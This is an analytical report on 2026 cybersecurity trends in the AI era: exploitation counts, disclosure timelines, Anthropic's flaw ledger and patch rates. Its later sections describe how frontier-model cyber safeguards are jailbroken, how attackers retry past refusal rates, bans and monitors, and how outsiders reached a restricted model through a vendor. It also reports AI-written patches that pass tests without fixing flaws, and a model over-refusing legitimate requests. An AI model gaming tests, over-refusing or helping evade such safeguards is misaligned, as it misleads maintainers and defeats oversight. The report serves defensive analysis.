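Google, which both develops models and tracks hackers, published Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) on 30 September. Greig (2026) reported its main figures for The Record. Google counted 141 exploited flaws from January to August, against 127 in all of 2025, so the monthly rate rose by about two-thirds. It attributed the rise to attackers quickly exploiting flaws that were already public, rather than to a surge in zero-days. In one case, an AI agent found a flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-access software. One group was exploiting the flaw within four days of its publication,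 and five more had joined within a week.

Google's researchers suggested that attackers might be using AI to study patches and announcements because this is easier than finding new flaws. If they are right, a new model helps attackers most by speeding up attacks on flaws that defenders have already found. A lab that helps defenders find more flaws would then also give attackers more to work on.

Governments have reacted to the speed. In June the US cybersecurity agency CISA ordered federal agencies to fix the most dangerous flaws within three days, according to *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026).

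### A steady share of a growing total

CVE is the public register in which each known flaw gets a number. On 13 November 2026, the security firm VulnCheck counted 100,222 entries for the year, and Cornelißen reports that attackers had exploited about 1.4% of them, or about 1,400. The same share of the 48,150 flaws recorded in 2025 would be about 670. The number of flaws that attackers use can therefore double even if the percentage stays the same.

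The share of registered flaws that have been exploited has fallen. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) puts it at 2.7% in late 2023, and *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report* (VulnCheck, 2026) gives 1.9% for the first half of 2025 and 1.4% for the first half of 2026. The number of exploited flaws has grown, but more slowly than the register. VulnCheck added 884 flaws to its list of exploited flaws in 2025 (VulnCheck, 2026). *CISA KEV 2026* (KBY Technologies, 2026) counted the additions to CISA's shorter list.

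| | 2025 | 2026 so far |
|---|---|---|
| All recorded flaws (the tracker CVE.ICU, in Cornelißen) | 48,150 | 97,664 by 14 November |
| Exploited flaws, VulnCheck's list | 884 | 1,363 by 13 November |
| Exploited flaws, CISA's list (KBY Technologies) | 224 | 324 by 27 November |
| Exploited flaws, Google's count (Greig) | 127 | 141 by the end of August |

The falling share is weak evidence about attackers, because some of the growth in the register comes from changes in record-keeping. Zero Day Clock, a public tracker, does not calculate the share because more organisations can now issue CVE numbers, which adds records without adding attacks. Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000* reported in June that some organisations had been entering old flaws, and that the number of flaws needing urgent repair had stayed flat.

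The monthly number of newly exploited flaws may have risen after the first half of 2026, when VulnCheck found 495, or about 83 a month. If it kept counting the same way, the total of 1,363 means another 868 in the next four and a half months, or more than 190 a month. GLM-5.3 and Astra came out during those months, and "Black October" happened, so people who favour delay might see the increase as the harm they predicted.

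There are other explanations, however. Attackers had far more published flaws to choose from, and VulnCheck's list also grows when the firm watches more software. In November, for example, VulnCheck published many flaws in OpenEMR, a free system for medical records, and set up vulnerable copies to detect attacks. Baines (2026) reports in *OpenEMR Electronic Health Record Platform Under Siege* that attackers began exploiting five of the new flaws within 24 hours, and that none of the OpenEMR flaws was on CISA's list. VulnCheck might have missed these attacks if it hadn't been watching for them.

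Data from the first half of the year gives little support to the fear of a wave of zero-days. According to Garrity, attackers had exploited 23.4% of the newly listed flaws on or before the day of publication, down from 28.9% in 2025. That is about 116 flaws in six months, compared with about 128 per half-year in 2025. However, the median time from a flaw's publication to evidence of exploitation fell from 120 days to 80.

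Garrity thinks the danger of flaws found by AI has been overhyped. Attackers had exploited 14 of the 1,061 flaws he could attribute to AI tools, or 1.3%, about the same rate as for other flaws. In VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), he counts 442 flaws credited to Anthropic, of which attackers had exploited two.

Garrity's figures are weak evidence that the models are harmless. Researchers found these flaws with AI and reported them so that maintainers could fix them, and if that process works, attackers should rarely get to use them. To decide on a release, labs need to know how many flaws attackers have found or exploited with AI, but attackers don't register those. The figures are better evidence against the worry that defenders mainly help criminals by publishing thousands of AI-found flaws.

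### Why the harm shows up late

Before a break-in appears in these counts, an attacker has to get and use the model, a victim has to notice, and someone has to work out which flaw the attacker used. Garrity's data end on 30 June, three weeks after Anthropic first sold a Mythos-class model to the public. Google's data end three days before Astra's release. VulnCheck's November count came 71 days after that release, less than the 80-day median, so more than half of the exploited flaws published on Astra's launch day might still have been missing from the list.

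Labs can see misuse sooner when they host the model themselves, but Anthropic spotted the Chinese campaign in September 2025 and did not tell the public until November.

Waiting for better data would not settle whether the April decision was right. Few attackers had Mythos Preview, so few attacks that spring could mean that the restriction worked or that the model would have done little harm anyway. By the time anyone could count the year's attacks, comparable models were on public sale. A lab choosing a release date must rely mostly on tests, which are available in time but leave out the defenders. The tests gave Anthropic a fairly good reason to keep exploit writing from the public in April, but they did not measure how many break-ins that would prevent.

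## How long a head start lasts and whether software gets fixed in time

Holding back a model only postpones break-ins unless defenders repair software in the meantime. A head start is long enough if they can find flaws, fix them and install the fixes before attackers get an equally capable model.

### How soon others caught up

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and released Claude Fable 5, a public model of the same class, 63 days later, on 9 June. Many partners had a head start longer than 63 days, because they had been using Mythos Preview for several weeks before the announcement. The head start also continued after 9 June against criminals who couldn't get round Fable 5's safeguards, since they gained little from its release.

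OpenAI took between 23 and 149 days to catch up with Mythos Preview. By 30 April, British government testers had found GPT-5.5 roughly level with it. In July, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK AI Security Institute, still counted both models among the largest jumps in hacking ability the institute had observed. Epoch AI's index, however, put GPT-5.5 about four months of progress behind. OpenAI had surely caught up by 3 September, when it released Astra.

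OpenAI and Anthropic both put safeguards on the models they sell, but attackers can strip the safeguards out of a model with open weights, so releasing one ends a head start more thoroughly. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August, 129 days after Mythos Preview, and Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Z.ai would hold back the weights for another two weeks. At the end of September, Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic wrote that models comparable to Mythos Preview "have now arrived".

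Epoch AI's numbers suggest that open-weight models may not have caught up with Mythos Preview. In *Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months*, Barry found in October that GLM-5.3 matched the scores the best closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. Counting back from August puts those scores in January or February, before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Anthropic's and Epoch AI's results may differ because their tests do. Anthropic tested whether GLM-5.3 could build a complete exploit on its own, while Epoch AI's index combines many tests, so a model could nearly match Mythos Preview at building exploits and still have a lower average.

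Estimates of how far open-weight models usually lag behind closed ones range from two to ten months, mostly because people measure different things. AISI found that GLM-5.2, released in June, matched a closed model released four months earlier on short hacking tasks, but got only as far as one released nearly seven months earlier when attacking a whole simulated network. In 2025, AISI had measured gaps of six to ten months. NIST also found that GLM-5.2's hacking ability was about equal to that of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. AISI warned that none of these results showed whether open-weight developers would repeat the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had just made.

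The gap is shorter for general ability. Epoch AI put it at four months on average since January 2026. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts the days between the first public sale of a closed model with a given score and the release of an open model's weights with the same score. By this measure, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. By 3 December it was 93 days behind, because no open model had beaten it in the 29 days since. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

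Raschka's figures probably understate the lag that matters for a decision about hacking. They cover general ability, and they count from the day a closed model went on public sale, which leaves out any weeks when only chosen defenders had it. Open-weight models also tend to do better on public tests. *How far behind are open models?* analysed 17 benchmarks and found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. A lab holding back a model that can hack could reasonably plan on about six months before an open equivalent appears, though a single fast release could halve that.

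Stealing a model's weights could end the lag in a day. The thief would have an equal model at once, and so would everyone else if the thief published the weights. The group that got into Mythos through a vendor only used the model without permission and did not take its weights.

Distillation is slower because the copier needs a very large number of the original model's answers to train on, and those are hard to collect from a model that only about fifty organisations can use. A restricted release therefore delays copying as well as misuse, since large-scale copying can start only when the lab opens the model to the public. Blocking answers about hacking gives limited protection, because training on ordinary programming answers still makes the copier's model better at programming, and much of a model's hacking ability comes from that. The length of the delay is hard to estimate in days, since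 companies that copy a rival's model have no reason to announce it.

### Ninety days, and forty-five more

People who find software flaws have conventions about when to publish them. In the 1990s software companies often ignored private reports, so some researchers published flaws immediately to force a fix, which also revealed the flaws to attackers. In 2000 the CERT Coordination Center, a group at Carnegie Mellon University that passes reports on to software makers, adopted a compromise of publishing after 45 days, with or without a patch. Google's Project Zero, a team founded in 2014 to find flaws, made 90 days the usual figure by giving every company the same deadline. In January 2015 it published a Windows flaw two days before Microsoft's planned fix. Microsoft complained, and Google added a 14-day extension for companies that were about to ship a patch.

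A shorter wait follows the patch, so that users can install it before attackers read how the flaw works. In May, Anthropic said the convention was to publish 90 days after discovery or, if a patch comes sooner, around 45 days after the patch, and that its own policy followed this convention. In *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*, Garrity complained that the policy contradicted itself, because according to one passage Anthropic would publish details as soon as there was a patch, and according to another it would wait 45 days. The passages are consistent if Anthropic publishes a brief notice first and the full technical details later, but it could have made that clearer.

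Suppose Anthropic reported a flaw to its maintainers on the day it announced Mythos Preview:

| Days after 7 April 2026 | Date | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 23 | 30 April | British testers have found GPT-5.5 roughly level with Mythos Preview |
| 63 | 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public |
| 90 | 6 July | The maintainers' deadline for a patch |
| 129 | 14 August | Z.ai announces GLM-5.3 |
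| 135 | 20 August | Full details come out, if the patch came on the last day |
| About 143 | Late August | Anyone can download GLM-5.3 |
| 149 | 3 September | OpenAI releases Astra |

The 63 days are 27 fewer than the normal 90-day disclosure window, so a maintainer could follow the convention fully and still ship the patch almost four weeks after Fable 5 went on sale. The wait after that patch would end just after Z.ai's announcement. This timetable is for a flaw that Anthropic reported on the first day, but Anthropic was still finding and reporting thousands more in the autumn.

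Ninety days is a maximum. Anthropic wrote in May that maintainers took two weeks on average to patch a serious bug that Mythos Preview had found, which is less than a quarter of 63 days. But that average presumably covered only the bugs that maintainers had already patched, and so early in the project, those were the ones that were quick to patch.

### Proving a finding without revealing it

Outsiders can't check that a flaw exists while it stays secret. Anthropic claimed in April to have found thousands of flaws but could describe very few. It responded by publishing a cryptographic hash of each finding in a public ledger. A hash is a short string of characters computed from a document of any length. The same document always gives the same string, changing one comma gives a completely different string, and nobody can work back from the string to the document.

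Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) lists what the document contains: the project, the place in the code, a technical description, steps to reproduce the flaw, severity ratings and a separate hash of the sample attack. At first, Anthropic publishes only the hash of the whole document, computed with a standard function called SHA-3-512. Once the disclosure window closes, it publishes the document too, so anyone can run the function on it and check that the result matches the published hash. Anthropic also promises never to remove a hash. If kept, that promise would prevent it from quietly dropping its mistakes.

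A match proves that Anthropic had written that exact description by the time the hash appeared on the public page. It doesn't prove that the flaw was real or serious. The date beside each entry comes from Anthropic's own records and can be earlier than the day it computed the hash. Outsiders can trust only the date the hash appeared on the page, which Anthropic updates in occasional batches.

### 629 patched, or 217

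By 2 November, Anthropic had told maintainers about 5,087 flaws in 680 open-source projects and knew of patches for 629 of those flaws, according to its dashboard (Anthropic, 2026). A week later VulnCheck, where Garrity works, said 217 had been fixed and called the result "a staggering failure". Both the 629 and the 217 come from Anthropic's site.

| Stage, 2 November 2026 | Number | Share of candidates | Share of flaws reported |
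|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates that the models produced | 37,966 | 100% | |
| Checked by an outside security firm | 6,376 | 16.8% | |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 | 13.4% | 100% |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 | 9.6% | 71.5% |
| Known to be patched | 629 | 1.7% | 12.4% |
| Marked "fixed" in the ledger | 217 | 0.6% | 4.3% |

KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), a German comparison of the two counts, explains that the 217 are the flaws among the 629 whose ledger entries have the status "fixed". Anthropic counts a flaw among the 629 as soon as a patch lands after the flaw is reported, whether or not the maintainer replied.

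It is less clear why 412 patched flaws lack the "fixed" label. Anthropic's practice of hiding a finding's details until its 45-day disclosure window closes can't explain most of them. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, found the same mismatch in early September, when Anthropic's site listed 421 flaws as patched and 202 as fixed. Eight weeks later, the 45 days had run out for all 219 flaws in the gap, yet the number marked fixed had risen by only 15. Perhaps Anthropic is slow to update the entries, or doesn't change the label when it discovers a patch itself and hasn't heard from the maintainer, but its glossary doesn't make this clear.

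The figure of 629 is the better estimate of how many flaws maintainers have patched. Garrity's own research supports this, because the 442 CVE entries he credits to Anthropic are twice the number he counts as fixed. An entry doesn't prove a patch exists, but maintainers usually publish the two together. The true total may be higher than 629, since maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it and Anthropic has to look for the change itself.

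VulnCheck also uses an unfair denominator. Most of the 37,966 candidates are unchecked guesses, and a maintainer can't fix a flaw that nobody has reported. The fair rate is 629 out of 5,087, or about one in eight. KIberblick notes that VulnCheck sells data about flaws and advertises its products under the post. This may explain the post's tone.

A patch rate of one in eight is still poor, though many of the reports were recent. Based on Garrity's September figures, maintainers had received about 2,300 reports by then. Even if all 629 patches were for those older reports, only about 27% of the flaws that maintainers had known about for eight weeks had a known patch. Over the same eight weeks, the number of reports rose by about 2,800 and patches by 208. At that pace, patching everything already reported would take more than three years. Some of the reports will turn out to be wrong or trivial,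 which would shorten that time.

None of this covers what Glasswing's partners fixed in their own products, and they don't have to report those fixes publicly. In May, Anthropic wrote that about 50 partners had found more than ten thousand serious flaws. Cloudflare, which carries a large share of the web's traffic, had found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious, and a Palo Alto Networks release had over five times as many patches as usual. The partners have paid security teams, so their fix rate is probably much higher than one in eight, but outsiders can't calculate it.

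### One flaw, from finding to installed patch

WolfSSL is a free library that encrypts connections on billions of devices. Mythos Preview found a critical flaw in it and built an exploit that forges certificates, the signed files a program uses to check that it has reached the real site. A criminal could have used the exploit to run a fake bank site that looked genuine. WolfSSL's developers had patched the flaw by 22 May. Most findings take much longer to patch, and even after a library is patched, the devices that use it still need the update.

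Anthropic first pays six outside firms to reproduce each crash, judge how bad it is and write a report, and it calls this work the rate-limiting step. The firms had confirmed 6,009 findings by November, but Anthropic had reported only 1,862 of them. Some of the rest were already known or not worth fixing, and others were real flaws that nobody had yet had time to report.

A delay in reporting a flaw gives other people time to find it. In September Garrity counted 18 published findings that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them. He also treats the ledger's 1,654 duplicates as evidence that others found the same flaws, but he seems to have misread the label. Anthropic's glossary defines a duplicate as a finding that matches another of Anthropic's own findings, so the number reflects poor bookkeeping rather than discoveries by other people. Anthropic acknowledges that it had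 already reported many of these duplicates, so some projects received the same bug more than once, which took up maintainers' time.

Anthropic has also sent reports without checking them, at the maintainers' request. It had sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reports this way by November. Maintainers see flaws sooner, but they have to check the reports themselves, often as volunteers. In *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, Poireault (2026) writes that Daniel Stenberg, the lead maintainer of curl, received 45 reports from Anthropic. Of the 34 that curl had published, 19 were not vulnerabilities, six were real but of low severity, and nine were awaiting a verdict.

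Curl is a hard case, but severity ratings are inflated elsewhere too. Garrity found that, among findings rated by both Claude and a maintainer, Claude rated 91.5% critical or high and the maintainers 51.3%. A maintainer who can't trust the ratings has to read every report to find the urgent ones. Several maintainers have told Anthropic they are severely short of time, and some have asked it to report more slowly, but any delay uses up part of the head start.

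KIberblick reports that since 26 October, curl has accepted reports of low- and medium-severity flaws only as public posts, because of the "avalanche" of them. The project no longer has to handle these reports in secret, and the disclosure window for those flaws is now zero days.

### What attackers learn from a fix

A patch also helps attackers until users install it. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes the Epoch AI experiment that measured how quickly GLM-5.3 could use patches to attack Firefox. Mozilla develops Firefox in public, so anyone can read a security fix in the source code before it reaches users. The researchers gave GLM-5.3 these unreleased fixes and up to 48 hours to attack the current release.

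It built a file-stealing web page that worked against all six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October. Each version required about $1,000 of computing, and the fastest attempt took 12 hours. None of the companies hosting the model blocked the work.

The $1,000 leaves out a lot of preparation. Ament and colleagues spent over $100,000 on Firefox in total, including building a realistic test environment. Their attacks on the most recent versions also needed a second, unpublished flaw to get past the browser's other defences. Mozilla fixed that flaw on 27 October, which should make the next attempt harder. A similar effort against Google's Chrome cost about the same and failed. Still, a criminal group would have to pay for the preparation only once.

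Attackers may not need the patch to find a flaw. Schneier (2026), in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, quotes a developer, Anil Madhavapeddy, who found that his AI agents could locate a flaw "*just by knowing roughly what it was about*", before there was a public fix. Open-source projects often warn a few trusted users early so that they can prepare, and a hint from any of those users might now be enough for an attacker to find the flaw. This is one developer's experience, but it suggests that keeping the details secret for 45 days protects users less than it used to.

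After developers publish a patch, users still have to install it. When WolfSSL's developers release a new version of the library, a router maker has to build it into its own software, test it and send it out, and then the routers' owners have to accept the update, which many never will. Moody's found that flaws attackers are already exploiting typically take three months to patch, Infosecurity Magazine reported in October. That is longer than the 63 days, even without counting the time to find the flaw and write the fix.

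### Ways to repair software faster

*Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* shortens the deadlines for flaws Anthropic reports from 1 January 2027. The new target is 30 days for critical and high-severity flaws and 45 days for the rest, with full details to follow 30 days after a patch. A maintainer who is making progress can ask for 14 more days. If attackers are already using the flaw, the target is seven days. If a maintainer hasn't answered within 15 days, Anthropic will aim to bring in an outside coordinator.

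On this timetable, a serious flaw would go from report to full publication in at most 60 days, barring extensions, which just fits within a 63-day head start. The reasoning is sound, because when several models can find the same flaw, keeping it quiet for 90 days mostly hides it from people who could protect themselves. But a shorter deadline doesn't give volunteers more time to fix flaws. If Anthropic enforces it strictly, it will publish unfixed flaws, probably a lot of them at current patch rates, and if it keeps granting exceptions, little will change. Anthropic was already enforcing the old deadline loosely. In June, Garrity identified ten findings that Anthropic had not revealed even though their 90 days had passed.

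Software makers can also shorten the time between writing a fix and shipping it. Firefox and Chrome now release updates every week. Ament and colleagues think even that may be too slow, because their exploits took less than two days. They suggest keeping security fixes out of the public code until the fixes are ready to ship. This would help a browser company more than a small project whose volunteers do all their work in the open. It may also stop working for anyone, because models are getting better at reconstructing source code from finished programs, which helps them identify a fix from the update itself.

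If too few people are available to write patches, AI could write them. Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet tested this at the password-manager company 1Password in *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*. They asked GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, both with the looser limits for verified defenders, to fix six serious, complicated flaws. They varied how the models worked, from a single attempt to free exploration, and how accurate the instructions were. A patch counted as a success only if it closed every known way to exploit the flaw and broke nothing else.

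Few of the model's patches fixed the underlying flaw. Often the model closed one route to the flaw and left another open, or added a check that passed the tests without correcting the mistake. Sometimes it changed how the program behaved. Mierczuk and colleagues conclude that a highly automated repair system is currently more likely to cause or hide problems than to fix them. They tested only six hard flaws, and labs have released better models since. But a patch that only looks right is worse than no patch in one respect, because the maintainer will stop working on the flaw. Anthropic's policy is more careful than full automation, since the company sends any machine-written patch as a labelled suggestion and offers to help the maintainer finish it.

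Anthropic has also tried giving maintainers more control. Its scanner for open-source projects, launched on 8 October, lets them request a scan when they want one and sort through the results themselves. The results take as much work to check as before, though, and maintainers do more of it. KIberblick's publisher does the opposite in its own small AI search, checking every finding before sending it. Maintainers have fixed 80% of the 120 flaws it reported, a far higher rate than Anthropic's, though on a scale more than forty times smaller.

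The remaining remedy is to pay people. *Claude狂挖3.8万个漏洞，竟然管挖不管埋？* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 量子位, describes the mood among open-source developers as a demand that whoever finds the flaws should also fix them. Anthropic originally committed $4 million in cash, which could pay wages, and 25 times as much in credits for its own models. Shared equally among the 680 projects that have received reports, the cash would come to less than $6,000 each. Anthropic has since partnered with Alpha-Omega, one of the groups it funds, to help maintainers sort through the reports.

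Some evidence suggests that flaws get fixed faster when paid staff do the work. In the three weeks after Anthropic launched Claude Security, its scanning tool for companies, customers used it to patch more than 2,100 flaws, or about 700 a week. In the autumn, open-source maintainers were patching about 26 of Anthropic's findings a week. The customers' flaws may have been easier to fix, and Anthropic was counting its own customers' successes. But those customers were using Opus 4.7, a weaker model than Mythos Preview, and Anthropic attributes their speed largely to their fixing their own code, while open-source fixes usually depend on volunteers.

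## Whether safeguards and identity checks hold after release

OpenAI started selling Astra four weeks after first suspecting that it was Critical, because it believed its safeguards would keep ordinary customers from using the model's most dangerous abilities. A lab with effective safeguards can sell a capable model before defenders have finished patching. If the safeguards fail, the release is nearly unrestricted, though the lab can still monitor use and close accounts.

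Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic promises that its safeguards will always hold. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 says breaking the cyber safeguards is "extremely difficult (though not impossible)". OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) says that some jailbreaks probably exist for any model, and that OpenAI aims only to make them slow and expensive to find.

### How long experts needed

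Labs worry most about universal jailbreaks, which work on many different forbidden requests without being redesigned. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found one for GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards after six hours of expert work. According to OpenAI, it worked on every malicious cyber request the company had supplied for the test, including long tasks in which the model acts as an agent. OpenAI then changed the safeguards several times, but the version it gave AISI to recheck had a configuration fault, so AISI couldn't confirm that the final safeguards worked. OpenAI reported that the final safeguards blocked all the serious jailbreaks its other outside testers had found.

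GPT-5.6 had stronger safeguards, but AISI still found universal jailbreaks in every round of testing, often within hours. These jailbreaks seemed to leave the model's hacking ability intact. OpenAI worked to block each one that AISI reported, but AISI expected further testing to find similar ones.

AISI's testers could read the safety monitor's reasoning and OpenAI's exact policy wording, and could see immediately how the classifiers had labelled each request. A criminal would have none of this information and would presumably need longer than a few hours. But only one criminal has to do the work if the others can copy the result.

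OpenAI also used more than 700,000 GPU-hours (hours of computing on one AI chip) to search automatically for universal jailbreaks. With blocking switched off, the best jailbreak barely reduced the model's performance on the CyberGym benchmark, where it solved 83.0% of tasks with the jailbreak and 83.6% without it. With the safeguards on, the same jailbreak at first succeeded on 10.0% of tasks, and on none after OpenAI made further changes. That last result shows only that OpenAI can block an attack it already knows about.

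Jailbreaks take longer than they used to. Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*, said that UK AISI had broken every leading model it tested, but that the time needed for some had risen from 10 minutes to 7 hours within six months. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* similarly found a fortyfold difference in the expert effort needed to jailbreak two models released six months apart, though only for certain kinds of request. Davies also found that a model's general capability was a poor predictor of its resistance to jailbreaks, so a lab has to work on resistance separately and can't assume that a more capable model will be harder to jailbreak.

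A lab such as OpenAI or Anthropic can fix a jailbreak only after learning of it, but a fix on its own servers applies to every customer at once. This gives labs a large advantage over software makers whose patches take months to reach users because users have to install them.

### What a refusal rate measures

Before Astra's release, OpenAI announced that the model had refused 91.5% of the requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives the margins of error, and results for other models:

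| Model | Disallowed cyber requests refused | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Thinking | 57.0% | 51.9% to 62.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59.0% | 53.9% to 64.1% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 79.8% | 75.4% to 83.5% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 87.5% | 83.8% to 90.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 91.5% | 88.4% to 94.4% |

Astra let through 8.5% of the requests and GPT-5.6 Sol let through 41%, a difference far too large to be chance. OpenAI tested the models alone, without the classifiers and monitoring used in the products. A customer would have to get past those too, so these rates don't measure how often attacks on the products succeed.

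The requests were also unusually hard. Other AI models wrote them with instructions to get past GPT models, and OpenAI says it designed the set to beat its earlier models, so part of Sol's poor score comes from the choice of test. Astra had been trained against some of the same attacker models. To account for this, OpenAI took half the requests from an attacker model it had kept out of Astra's training.

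A model can also score well by refusing too much, since one that refused every request would score 100%. GPT-6 Luna, the smallest of the GPT-6 models, scored almost eight points higher than GPT-6 Sol, but OpenAI notes that some of Luna's higher scores may reflect a tendency to refuse legitimate requests as well.

Better evidence comes from people who attacked Astra with its safeguards on. OpenAI counted a jailbreak only if it unlocked forbidden behaviour and left the model good enough at writing exploits to be dangerous. Four private testing firms found none that did both. The firms could see which layer had blocked each attempt, so this result is stronger than it would be with ordinary access. But OpenAI's own searches found new jailbreaks that got the model to help with exploits. The company added protections against them and is still testing whether variations get through.

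### An attacker who keeps trying

A refusal rate describes one attempt, but an attacker can make many. If every attempt on Astra has an 8.5% chance of getting a forbidden answer, regardless of earlier attempts, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − 0.915^*n*, or 51% after 8 attempts, 83% after 20 and 99% after 50. With Sol's 59% refusal rate, the chance is 65% after two attempts. On these assumptions, Astra's improvement would delay a patient attacker by an afternoon.

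Account bans can make an attacker much less likely to succeed. If OpenAI closed an account at the third failed attempt, an attacker with one account would have a 23% chance of getting a forbidden answer before losing the account. With ten accounts, the attacker would get 30 attempts, and the chance would go back up to 93%. How well bans work therefore depends on how well the lab can stop the same person from opening another account.

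An attack usually takes more than one forbidden answer. If it takes five, and each attempt succeeds or fails independently, the attacker has about a 1 in 12,000 chance of getting all five before the third failure. OpenAI relies on similar reasoning when it argues that severe harm takes a chain of successful steps and that it has put barriers along the whole chain.

That calculation no longer holds if the attacker finds a universal jailbreak. If the wording that works for the first step also works for the other four, the attacker only has to get past the safeguards once, and the chance of completing the attack goes back up to 23%. AISI's results on GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 therefore matter more than any average refusal rate.

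The other assumptions fail in both directions:

- **The same chance every time.** The 8.5% is an average over many different requests. Some wordings may work almost always and others never, so repeating a failed one could be useless, while a good one keeps working until the lab notices. Attackers also learn from their failures, which raises their chances as they go.
- **No other safeguards.** In a deliberately difficult test, GPT-5.6's monitoring system caught 80.6% of high-risk cyber activity. If Astra's monitor were equally good and made its mistakes independently of the model, the chance per attempt would fall from 8.5% to about 1.6%, and an attacker would need 42 attempts instead of 8 for an even chance. In practice the two will sometimes make the same mistake.
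- **Reliable bans.** OpenAI doesn't ban people automatically after three refusals, and it describes account-level enforcement as "a coarse tool" because honest security work can look suspicious. It can also make Astra refuse more for an account it considers high-risk, so an attacker's chances may shrink well before a ban.

OpenAI has a more realistic test, in which automated attackers converse with the model and adjust to its answers. They get a fixed number of attempts, and the model passes only if it resists every attempt. OpenAI reports that Astra did better than earlier models on this test too, although it was again tested without the surrounding safeguards.

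### What counts as breaking Fable

Anthropic's results for its Fable models are hard to compare with OpenAI's because they mostly come from people looking for jailbreaks rather than from tests on a fixed set of requests. Bansal's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 Ships Tiered Cyber Safeguards* relays that outsiders spent over 1,000 hours on Fable 5 in a bug bounty, which rewards people for reporting weaknesses, without finding a universal jailbreak. Soon after the launch, a hacker claimed to have broken the model. Anthropic replied that this wasn't a real jailbreak, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*.

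The dispute over the jailbreak that led the US government to act against Fable in June was also about what counts as a jailbreak. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) confirms that Amazon researchers got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic then gave the exploit task to eight other models, and all of them completed it, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's weakest. Anthropic nevertheless trained a new classifier, which blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. Like OpenAI's 0%, this figure covers one known attack and can't be compared with Astra's 91.5%.

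Anthropic explains the episode with what it calls a safety margin. It sets the classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, so that someone who gets slightly past them gets answers only to those requests. By this account, Amazon's researchers got no further than that margin. This is a sensible way to build a filter, but it also makes it easier for a lab to dismiss a jailbreak as minor.

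Anthropic has drafted a scale from 0 to 4 for rating the severity of cyber jailbreaks. A jailbreak scores higher if it gives attackers more than they could get elsewhere, works on more kinds of task, takes less effort to turn into an attack and is easier to find out about. If it adds nothing to existing tools, it scores 0 regardless of the other factors. Anthropic gives the example of a jailbreak that gets a model to find Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software. In December 2021 that jailbreak would have been serious, but today it would score 0 because every scanner can detect the flaw.

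The scale is right to compare what a jailbreak unlocks with what other tools already offer, since unlocking something everyone already has does no extra harm. It also leaves room for judgement about which other tools count. In June, Anthropic wrote that nobody had found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5. In September, it wrote that it had found no evidence of a "critical severity" one for Fable 5.1. Critical is the top level of the scale, so the September statement would still be true if testers had found a jailbreak one level down.

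### Getting in without a jailbreak

Someone with a login to a restricted model may not need to trick it. On 7 April, the day Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, a small group of outsiders from a private Discord channel got access to it, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model*. Fortune (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that one of them worked for an Anthropic contractor. The group combined this person's access with leaked information about Anthropic's practices to work out where the company hosted the model. They reportedly didn't use it for cyberattacks, but they used it continuously and still had access when the story came out about two weeks later.

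In a statement quoted in Jungco's *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic’s Mythos AI* (2026), Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access "through one of our third-party vendor environments" and had found no sign of any effect on its core systems. Anthropic did not confirm in the statement that the outsiders had used the model. They very probably had, since Bloomberg had reportedly seen screenshots and a live demonstration, according to Developments Today's *Anthropic Reviews Reported Access to Restricted AI Model*.

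The case shows that a lab can't treat the number of organisations it has approved as the number of people who can reach the model. Anthropic had chosen its partners carefully, but the group got in through a supplier. A ransomware gang with the same contractor's access would have had Mythos Preview for two weeks of the 63-day head start. Restriction wasn't pointless, though, because a few people on Discord are still far fewer than would have had access if the model were public.

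Verified access has a similar weakness. An identity check establishes who opened an account, which isn't always the person using it. OpenAI says the threats to Astra include compromised accounts of trusted users and trusted users who go beyond their approved work. It doesn't estimate how common either is. There seems to be no well-documented case yet of criminals buying or stealing a verified account to use one of these models.

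Such an account would be worth having. In OpenAI's tests, Astra completed 2.4% of requests to write a proof-of-concept exploit, which demonstrates that a flaw is real, under the standard safeguards. With the looser limits of Daybreak Blue it completed 92%. For simulated attacks of the kind companies run on themselves, the rate rose from 7.4% to 76.9%. A thief with a Blue account could skip most of the work of finding a jailbreak. (Blue still blocks most of the riskiest work, and Astra completed only 3.5% of a separate set of advanced requests.)

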